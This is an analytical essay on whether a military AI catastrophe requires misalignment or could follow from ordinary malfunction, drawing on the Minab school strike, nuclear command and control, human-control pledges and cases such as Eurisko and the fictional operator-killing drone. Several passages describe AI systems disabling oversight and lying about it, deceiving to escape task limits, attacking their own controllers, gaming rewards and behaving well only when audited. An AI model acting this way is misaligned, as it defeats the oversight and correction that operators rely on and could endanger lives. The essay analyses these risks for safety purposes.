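# Does a military AI catastrophe require misalignment, or is ordinary malfunction enough?

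## Where AI sits in military decisions, and what is in dispute

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, rank targets, plan strikes and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. People who worry that this could end in catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a major war or a nuclear exchange, disagree about how. Some mainly fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers or operators did not intend. They see military automation as the shortest path from misalignment to catastrophe, because a government gives the system force that it would otherwise have to seize. Others reply that catastrophe does not require misalignment. In their view, a faulty classifier in the same position could start a war without having any goal, an enemy could fool a classifier that works properly, and two rivals could escalate into war while every system on both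 sides worked as designed.

Both worries appear in a VOA news story from late November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes will recur until a catastrophic one forces a rethink. He added that concrete scenarios of how such an error would start or widen a war are still lacking. The story also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems far more capable than themselves. Wang was writing about society at large, not weapons, and the claim about a shortest path connects the two subjects.

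One way to avoid the dispute is to ignore causes. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes that control over a military operation has failed once accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions in the time the mission allows, regardless of what the system was pursuing, if anything. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to shut a system down, but it does not help a designer decide which fault to guard against beforehand.

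### From sensor to weapon

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps that lead from a possible target to a strike: detection, identification, assessment, recommendation, authorisation and execution. AI could be used at any of them. The US missile strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a good example to follow because officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation have described it to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The officials are anonymous and the Pentagon has not released its report, so some details may change.

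Detection means noticing that something is there. Sensors collect images, and computer-vision models can scan them for buildings, vehicles or launchers faster than analysts can. Satellites had photographed the site at Minab for years. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military compound next to it, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

Identification attaches a label to what the sensors found. An AI classifier can propose the label, but in this case it was an old one from US records, which listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. At least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

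In the assessment step, staff weigh what a target is worth, whether they may lawfully attack it and who else would die. AI can summarise the intelligence or estimate how many civilians are nearby. The Pentagon also had specialists in civilian harm to help with this step, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of their units. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site.

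AI was used most in the recommendation stage, which produces the ranked list that goes to commanders. Centcom used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for planners. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to draw up target lists. Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, and the school was one of the recommended targets for the first day.

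Lawyers and operational commanders then review and authorise the targets. A military could let software approve some classes of target outright, or reach nearly the same result informally by giving reviewers only enough time to agree. In Iran, the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, reduced the time for finalising them.

Execution was conventional: two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

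The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that the available reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack a school. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, but the officials blame overreliance on it. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though nobody has explained why. The tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. Nothing in the account suggests that any system had a goal of its own. The strike was terrible, but it was not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Whether an error or an unintended goal could lead, through a similar chain, to harm thousands of times larger remains an open question.

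### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is decision support, meaning AI that informs or advises a human who formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, detects, selects and engages targets with no further human action. The United States is investing in both. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

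Decision-support systems may matter more than autonomous weapons for catastrophe on the scale of a major war, though autonomous weapons get most of the public debate. The damage from a drone that picks the wrong target is usually limited by its range and payload, while an AI system's assessment or list of options can reach a commander opening a campaign or a president weighing a nuclear reply.

It is also what militaries now use at scale. US forces hit more than 5,500 targets within two weeks of the start of the Iran war, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's head, said that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or even days to seconds, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools, but press reports named Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model.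 If those reports are right, the software around the kill chain already includes a general-purpose model of the kind that arguments about misalignment usually concern, as well as narrow image classifiers.

Cooper's assurance concerns who holds the authority. In this dispute, delegation also includes giving an AI system influence that amounts to authority. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the timeline so much that they need AI to keep up.

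### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems that detect attacks, authorise nuclear use and transmit the orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions that US doctrine gives it. Force management keeps weapons and crews ready. Planning prepares the options for using them. Situation monitoring watches foreign forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making is the review and consultation over whether to use the weapons, which in the United States is the president's choice. Force direction turns that choice into orders to fire or to stop. The equipment, communications, facilities and people that carry out these functions are called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Shanahan, a retired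 general who ran the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, points out that a much larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into these systems or could do so.

Early warning falls under situation monitoring. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, radars track the object, and operators judge whether it is an attack. Time is short because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive sooner. Confirming the warning and reaching the president take up part of that time. Under a launch-on-warning policy, a government fires its own missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them, so its leader may have only minutes to decide. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in a crisis that builds more slowly.

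*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes warning systems as already semi-automated, with people interpreting their output. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find links that analysts miss. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect a failing sensor. Detecting failing sensors would help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

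Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is a different problem from judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on political and military context that the system may lack. Software that filters missile tracks has a narrow task with a right answer, and its failures are limited to that task. A system that advises on what an adversary intends, or on how the president should respond, can influence the outcome far more, whether through error or through an unintended goal.

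How far governments have brought AI into nuclear operations is hard to establish. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures, though he thought it was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. Less than a year later the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was going ahead. So AI is no longer entirely absent from American NC3, at least in peripheral functions. Williams goes further and calls AI's role in nuclear operations an emerging reality, but the deployments she cites are in the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so her claim is an inference, though a reasonable one.

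Outsiders know even less about Russia and China. The Soviet system Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", is one old precedent for automating the final steps. Its builders designed it to send launch orders even if a first strike had killed the leadership. A government might have reasons to automate those steps again. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

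### Promises of human control

The United States made the broadest promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment back to warning and assessment. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

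Later commitments have mostly dropped it. The United States spent about two years seeking a matching statement from China, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed something simpler, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi would not call this an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting, and Shanahan describes the consensus as nonbinding. It still allows AI to detect, assess and recommend. Chris McGuire, another former official in the same conversation, thinks it should. He says that describing the policy as "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning, and that the president must be the one to press the button.

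Congress set much the same limit in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. In U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, legislators welcomed AI tools that could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, while urging care. They also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorisation stays with humans. The section's wording is narrower, because it requires a person to act in carrying out the president's decision but does not limit what AI may contribute to that decision. It also includes no reporting duty or penalty.

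Attempts to go further have made little progress. Frudd reports that Mark Kelly introduced two Senate bills on human responsibility and AI in defence in June 2026, and that neither has passed. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), a weak source on this. India, which has nuclear weapons, did tell a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

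The newest commitment is the broadest in subject but the least specific. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described two points of agreement, that people should always be "involved" when SI makes a military decision of any kind, and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

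This covers both conventional and nuclear war, whereas the 2024 statement covered only nuclear. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes it, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi speaks only of keeping AI "under human control" and does not mention weapons. The declaration that Trump and Xi agreed to with Vladimir Putin the same day, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

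The two halves of Bessent's statement also differ in scope, since one covers any military decision and the other covers only major actions, a term nobody has defined. Requiring that people be "involved" is a weak requirement. If, as Centcom says, people made the final decisions throughout the Iran campaign, the strike on the Minab school would have met it.

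## What separates misalignment from malfunction

Nothing in the officials' account of the Minab strike suggests that a system had a goal of its own. To reach the same conclusion about a future accident, an investigator would have to know how a system that malfunctions differs from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The main reference works on AI risk are of limited help because they often use one word for both kinds of failure.

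### How official documents draw the line

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to an official survey of the field. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This grouping is reasonable for separating intended from unintended harm, but it doesn't show whether the AI system was pursuing a goal.

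The definitions also overlap. The summary of the chapter on loss of control describes a misaligned system as one whose goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. A few pages later, the experts define misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with those intentions. Their example is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which they call misaligned in the sense that nobody intended its output. In that sense, almost any unreliable system is misaligned, including a radar classifier that mistakes a flock of geese for a missile, since the experts define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended.

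*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a much narrower definition. It counts harm as misalignment only when an AI system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system does not realise that it is causing harm. The paper acknowledges that this is narrower than common usage. It also has no single category for loss of control, which it divides among misuse, misalignment and structural risks. An accident investigator would find the definition difficult to apply, because it is hard to establish what a neural network knew.

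Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to reconcile the Safety Report's classification with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which links loss of control to misalignment. They treat misalignment as one of two kinds of malfunction. In misalignment, a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended. In "pure malfunction", the system stops functioning as intended and misalignment plays no part. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models that read text in chunks called tokens. One token, a nonsense name beginning "SolidGold", was so rare that the models had never learned to use it. When a user asked what the name referred to, the model explained the word "distribute".

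Stix and colleagues hold that loss of control requires both a trigger, which can be either misalignment or pure malfunction, and what they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a sufficiently capable AI system already has, or could get, the resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. They compare it to an assembled bomb that needs only a spark. People can create this state by installing a capable system where failures would do serious harm and giving it wide authority. The same AI poses little danger of this kind when transcribing a military archive but a good deal in an active targeting system. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

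They add that an AI system could create the vulnerability itself, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to gain resources that nobody meant it to have. This is less convincing, because a system that gets around its limits to gain resources is already working towards something its developers did not want, so it is misaligned before anything triggers the catastrophe. The bomb comparison fits better when a military gives the system its access. The system can then be harmless until it fails, and a pure malfunction may do as much immediate damage as a wrong goal would.

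Stix and colleagues expect most paths out of a state of vulnerability to end in loss of control. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, AI systems would have to work perfectly for as long as they were in service, so every deployment carries a risk. Their argument holds only if the odds of failure stay the same. A constant 1% chance of a triggering malfunction each year adds up to about 39% over 50 years, but if the chance halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether operators learn from small failures faster than they expand what the systems are allowed to do, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to keep expanding it. They also claim that some malfunction is necessary, but this applies to loss of control and not to war, since rivals can drift into war while every system works as designed.

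### How a system gets a wrong goal

For military catastrophe, it is useful to call a system misaligned if it pursues an unintended goal, and purely malfunctioning if it fails to work as intended without pursuing one. The threatening chatbot then counts as a pure malfunction unless someone can show that it was pursuing an outcome.

Developers can give a system the wrong goal by rewarding a poor stand-in for what they want, which researchers call goal misspecification. The Safety Report describes an experiment in which AI systems that learned from people's ratings of their answers became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The evaluators wanted the truth but were rewarding persuasion. When a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the job, researchers call it reward hacking.

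A wrong goal can also arise when the reward is right. In goal misgeneralisation, a system generalises wrongly from its training. In the standard example, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The DeepMind researchers point out that such behaviour has two possible explanations. The system's goal may change with its inputs, or its trainers may have been wrong about the goal from the start and learned this only when the situation changed. An enemy could also plant a wrong goal by poisoning the training data.

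The coin agent's competence distinguishes it from an ordinary failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the phenomenon as robust capabilities combined with an undesired goal. It uses the term "capability failure" for cases where a model is not capable of pursuing the intended goal at all. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or to have a "desire" for it, so it can apply to quite simple systems.

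*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) points out that goal failures are often hard to tell from capability failures in practice, because a system with a badly wrong goal tends to perform badly as well. It adds that such a system is unlikely to be deployed. All the examples of goal misgeneralisation it covered came from demonstrations, not deployed systems. A military buyer's trials should screen out systems with badly wrong goals, but they would pass a system whose goal matches the intended one on the test range and departs from it in a war.

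### Testing for a goal from the outside

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that describing a system in terms of desire or ambition can obscure the causal question, since a system can be dangerous without being hostile. Such descriptions are tempting when a system plans, negotiates or works through a task in steps. An investigator can instead look at the system's behaviour and ask whether the error persists across situations, whether the system finds another means when someone blocks its current one, and whether it resists or hides from correction.

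If a system is pursuing a goal, its errors should lean the same way across different situations, which statisticians would call bias rather than variance. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a small version of this test in a grid world, where a policy (the rule that picks an agent's moves) has to reach a goal square. A misgeneralising policy navigated to the wrong square when they moved the goal, and a policy that had memorised only one route got stuck when they moved the starting point. They then calculated whether each path looked more like that of an "agent", which acts to bring about some outcome, or a "device", which merely turns inputs into outputs. The policy that went to the wrong square looked more like an agent, as did one that always found the right square, while the policy that got stuck looked more like a device.

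Persistent error is weak evidence of misalignment by itself, because a badly calibrated radar also errs the same way every time. Stronger evidence is that the system is goal-directed, meaning that it finds another way to the same outcome when someone blocks the first. Goal-directedness comes in degrees. A heat-seeking missile can follow a turning target, but only by changing course, while a language model with access to email, code and a map has many more ways to get round an obstacle.

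Resistance to correction is the strongest sign of misalignment, but an investigator has to distinguish it from an error that merely persists. The old label on the Minab school remained after an analyst's correction because two databases were not connected, and no system acted to preserve it. In laboratory tests described in the Safety Report, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. This was resistance to correction, but the researchers had supplied the goal and the urgency, so the result is better evidence that models can behave this way than that they would do so unprompted.

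If a test finds no resistance in an image classifier, there is none, because a classifier has no way to hide it. The same result is less conclusive for a model that can recognise a test, since it might behave well only until the test is over. The Safety Report notes that current models regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. If that is right, the tests cannot reveal what a system's goal is, but they can still predict how the system will respond when someone intervenes. When "it has a wrong goal" and "it is broken" predict the same response to every intervention, an investigator does not need to decide between them.

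### The network that learned the weather

AI lecturers have long told a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the photographs perfectly, including some it had not seen before, but failed on a fresh set. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

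The story of the neural network and the tanks is probably untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected the known versions and found that they disagree about almost everything, including the decade, the country, whether the tanks were real or plywood, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None can be traced to an original report. The story most likely began with a talk in the early 1960s, after which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The engineer Laveen Kanal worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at about that time, but he later recalled that the method worked well, and an early report on related research describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeated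 the story as fact in a 1992 book. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, does have a source, but the researchers had deliberately trained that classifier badly.

The tank story may be invented, but it describes a real kind of fault, so the tests are worth applying to it. The error would persist, since the network would report a tank in every wood photographed under cloud. If someone evened out the lighting, the network would have no other method to fall back on, and it could neither resist retraining nor hide from it. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, one could say either that the network competently pursues the wrong goal of detecting clouds or that it lacks the capability to detect tanks. No experiment would distinguish between these descriptions, so the case stays undecided.

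If this is misalignment, it is a weak form. The network applies a rule that the Army did not want, and in that sense has the wrong objective, but that objective only determines which pictures it misclassifies. Retraining it on photographs taken in mixed weather would fix the problem. Branwen complains that the story confuses this kind of data bias with the more dangerous problem of AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. That seems right, and the distinction applies to military classifiers generally. A faulty classifier could still help start a war, but it would not work around the people trying to stop it.

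### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko is hard to classify for a different reason. It was clearly good at reaching a goal, but the goal itself may have been wrong. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote it to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for changing its own rules. In 1981 he entered it in the US championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of starships on a budget of a trillion credits. Its fleet had 96 ships, mostly stationary and lightly armoured, with many small weapons. It won, and its win led to extensive changes to the rules. In 1982 Eurisko found that the rules allowed a fleet to destroy its own ships, which let it keep much the same strategy, and it won again. The organisers said they would abolish the championship if it won a third time, and Lenat withdrew it.

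The program produced the same kind of solution from one year to the next, and when the organisers blocked it, the program reached much the same result another way. It did not resist anything, and retiring it caused no trouble. Lenat also guided much of the process, since he entered the program again under the new rules.

By the definition used here, Eurisko was not misaligned, because Lenat wanted to win and it won, although the organisers disliked the outcome. The Safety Report allows misalignment to be judged against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so under its definition one could argue that Eurisko was misaligned. The answer would also change if Lenat had wanted something he did not specify, such as a fleet that a real navy could use, because scuttling its own ships would then have exploited a badly specified goal. A commander who asks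 an AI planner for a winning plan could run into the same problem. If the plan sacrifices a friendly unit, whether the planner was misaligned depends on what the commander intended but left out of the request. The question already had some practical relevance in the 1980s, because Eurisko's victories drew the attention of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which went on to fund much of Lenat's later work.

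### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone learned to destroy air-defence missiles. The drone scored points for each missile it destroyed, but its human operator sometimes told it to hold fire. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers penalised this, he said, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. His words appear in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*.

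There was no such simulation. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the drone came from a thought experiment outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators in a simulation* reproduces the correction. The Air Force also denied running any such test. The story therefore provides no evidence about whether or how often this happens.

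The imaginary drone is a clear illustration of misalignment because it meets every test. It keeps pursuing points as circumstances change. After the trainers penalise killing the operator, it attacks the tower, the channel through which people could correct it. Its goal is misspecified because it earns points for destroying missiles whether or not it obeys.

Experts still disagreed over how seriously to take it. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, did not think it could have happened as described. Paul Scharre told DefenseScoop that learning agents do surprising things, but seldom because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. More often they take directions literally or find a hack in their reward system. His example was a Tetris-playing program that learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

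Scharre's point affects how to interpret Hamilton's drone example. A program that learns by trial and error could stumble on killing the operator and repeat it because its score went up, without planning to or understanding what an operator is. It would then attack the tower only after its trainers had changed the scoring and run it again. In that case, it would find the new method during training, where people can watch it and discard the result. A drone that worked out the tower's role by itself during a mission would be far more dangerous. Hamilton's wording doesn't make clear which he had in mind.

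### A targeting system rewarded for kills

Suppose a military trains a system to mark enemy vehicles in drone footage and rewards it for every strike that the damage report records as a kill. This reward is plausible because kills are easier to count than correct decisions.

The arithmetic shows why such a system would inflate its identifications. Let *p* be the probability that an object is an enemy vehicle, *r* the reward for a kill and *c* the penalty for a wrong strike. Marking the object raises the expected reward when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/(*r* + *c*). If the penalty is nine times the reward, the system gains on average only by marking objects that are more than 90% likely to be enemy vehicles. If the developers leave out the penalty, it gains by marking anything that might be one. If the damage reports count burnt-out tractors as kills,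 the system is also rewarded for marking tractors.

How to classify the inflation depends on how the developers built the system. A fixed classifier with a low threshold is, like the tank network, misaligned only in the weak sense. It consistently identifies too many targets, and an engineer can correct it by raising the threshold.

A system that the military retrains every week on recent strikes is harder to classify as misaligned or malfunctioning. After the engineer raises the threshold, the system's confidence scores may rise until the doubtful objects pass again, because retraining rewards whatever leads to recorded kills. The system has then found another way to the same result, though only through retraining. One investigator could reasonably call this a badly designed training loop, and another could say that the system pursues recorded kills. Both would expect the scores to climb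 again after each correction until someone changes the reward.

The clear case of misalignment would be an AI agent that responds to the higher threshold by counting one vehicle twice, or by requesting camera angles that make tractors look like launchers, but reports accurately whenever auditors are checking. For the first few weeks, though, all of these systems could produce a target list that is too long, so an investigator would learn more from what each one did after the threshold changed than from the list.

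Distinguishing misalignment from malfunction matters because a repair that helps with one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score those results. Better predictions will probably help if the system fails through incompetence, but they can make things worse if the scoring is systematically wrong, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. If a military responded to false identifications with sharper cameras and a stronger planner, it would improve a classifier that had been limited by poor images, but it would also help an agent whose goal was recorded kills to find more objects that pass for targets.

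## The argument that military automation shortens the path to catastrophe

An AI agent that pads a target list to collect recorded kills can do only as much damage as the weapons and commanders that act on the list. People who call military automation the shortest path from misalignment to catastrophe expect that reach to grow. Several authors have supplied parts of their argument, though none of them set out to defend the whole. Put together, it has five premises:

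1. Militaries will delegate more decisions to AI systems, either by giving them formal authority or by relying on advice that people seldom overrule.
2. Delegation will put decisive force within reach of a few systems.
3. Some of those systems will be misaligned.
4. A misaligned system with that access could cause a catastrophe without first gaining weapons, money or superintelligence.
5. People could not stop it in time.

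Only premise 3 is specific to misalignment. Premise 4 contains the word "misaligned", but it is still plausible with "faulty" instead, because people may be too slow to stop either kind of system. Someone who rejects premise 3 can therefore accept most of the argument and still expect a catastrophe.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubt about each one produces greater doubt about the conclusion. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is only an illustration, and some premises support each other. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that autonomy is most useful when communications are cut or decisions must be very fast. No human can step in under those conditions, so the more premise 1 comes true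 there, the more likely premise 5 becomes.

### Christiano's cascade

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early and much-discussed source for premise 3. It is about a whole economy run by AI, in which armies are one of several automated institutions.

Christiano's argument starts with training, in which developers search over a huge number of candidate policies and keep those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because systems that perform well get deployed and consulted. Developers therefore could not use the score alone to tell it apart from a policy that does what they want. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking policies would appear by default, but said he did not know how often. In the comments on his post, he added that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem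 well enough to avoid catastrophe.

As long as people can replace them, influence-seeking systems do best by being useful and looking harmless. The danger comes when society relies so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expected the first such failure to come during a crisis, such as a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. This takes other systems further from their training conditions, and they fail too. Frightened people and collapsing institutions add to the damage.

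This cascade combines misalignment with pure malfunction. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because cooperating no longer benefits them, while others break down on unfamiliar inputs. Malfunction alone could start and spread a cascade. Christiano came close to saying this when he wrote that the immediate results might be hard to tell from an ordinary breakdown of brittle systems, or from war. He thought the key difference was that people would afterward face sophisticated influence-seeking systems that they probably could not remove. His scenario therefore better supports the claim that misalignment could cause permanent loss of human control than the claim that misalignment is needed to cause a war.

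One reader objected that the systems with the most influence would also lose the most in a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other. This is a fair point about systems that are doing well under existing institutions, but it is weaker for a system that its owners are about to replace.

Christiano also described a version without open violence, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. Their attempts to respond depend on the same automated institutions. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that the post left readers imagining a future without robot armies, when every effective army would by then be robotic. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, and thought people would be in trouble with or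 without a literal robot army. If he is right, military force is one of several routes to takeover, and his post gives no reason to think it is the shortest.

More recent evidence for premise 3 comes from laboratories. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* discusses reports from August 2026 on agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. The agents found shared infrastructure they could communicate through, and used deceit to get around the limits of their tasks. The essay urges defence establishments to act before swarms of such agents enter chains of command. None of this happened in a military system, and an agent that cheats on a test may only be trying to raise its score.

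### Command without refusal

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for premise 2. Torges describes an army as a network that breaks a large order, such as taking an island, into many small ones for ships, landing craft and guns. Officers and soldiers nearly always obey, but in rare cases they question an order that does not fit what they can see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. They can therefore delay or stop a corrupt order from the top.

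Automation removes these people from the bottom up. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed plane directs a handful of autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. A drone mothership automates the next level up, since it can take an order to suppress a sector's air defences and divide the work among a swarm by itself. Militaries could keep replacing levels until one person commanded a fully automated force, which Torges treats as the extreme case. The danger rises well before that point, because it depends on how few nodes (people or machines that pass on orders) control a decisive share of the force.

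Torges expects competition to push armies toward this concentration of command even if no one wants it. He names three threats that could exploit it: outside hackers, insiders planning a coup, and the autonomous systems themselves. He lists catastrophic mistakes together with misalignment under the third threat, which makes sense for his purpose because a mistaken order and a hostile one would pass equally easily down a chain in which nobody objects. Premise 2 therefore supports people who fear malfunction as much as people who fear misalignment. His remedies, adapted from nuclear command, are to authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any node can reach, and check the orders given at the top.

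Torges's model does not fully match premise 3, because he asks what happens when "perfectly loyal" machines replace people, and a misaligned machine is not loyal. If the machines are perfectly loyal, a bad order has to come from a superior or a hacker. The harm a misaligned machine can do depends on its place in the chain of command. A misaligned drone endangers only what it can hit itself, but a misaligned mothership endangers everything its swarm can hit, provided that the drones below it obey.

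A shared model could do similar damage without holding a high position. If the drones, the mothership and the planning software all run on versions of one model, an unintended goal or an ordinary defect may be present at every level. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that designers counted as independent. Militaries have reason to build on the same few models. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center explains that developers can customise general-purpose models for military work, and gives Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as the most prominent examples. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Neither source shows that a single model is used throughout a chain of command today.

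### How much force a system would need

Premise 4 is easier to believe for some weapons than for others. In a chapter on military AI as a global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, over a period ranging from minutes to several years. They doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will cause one in the near term, because production limits and costs make swarms uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They see much more potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons, and outline six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

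The chapter largely sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, though it notes that AGI's risks could be especially significant in a military setting. Its main case for taking military AI seriously as a catastrophic risk therefore does not rely on premise 3.

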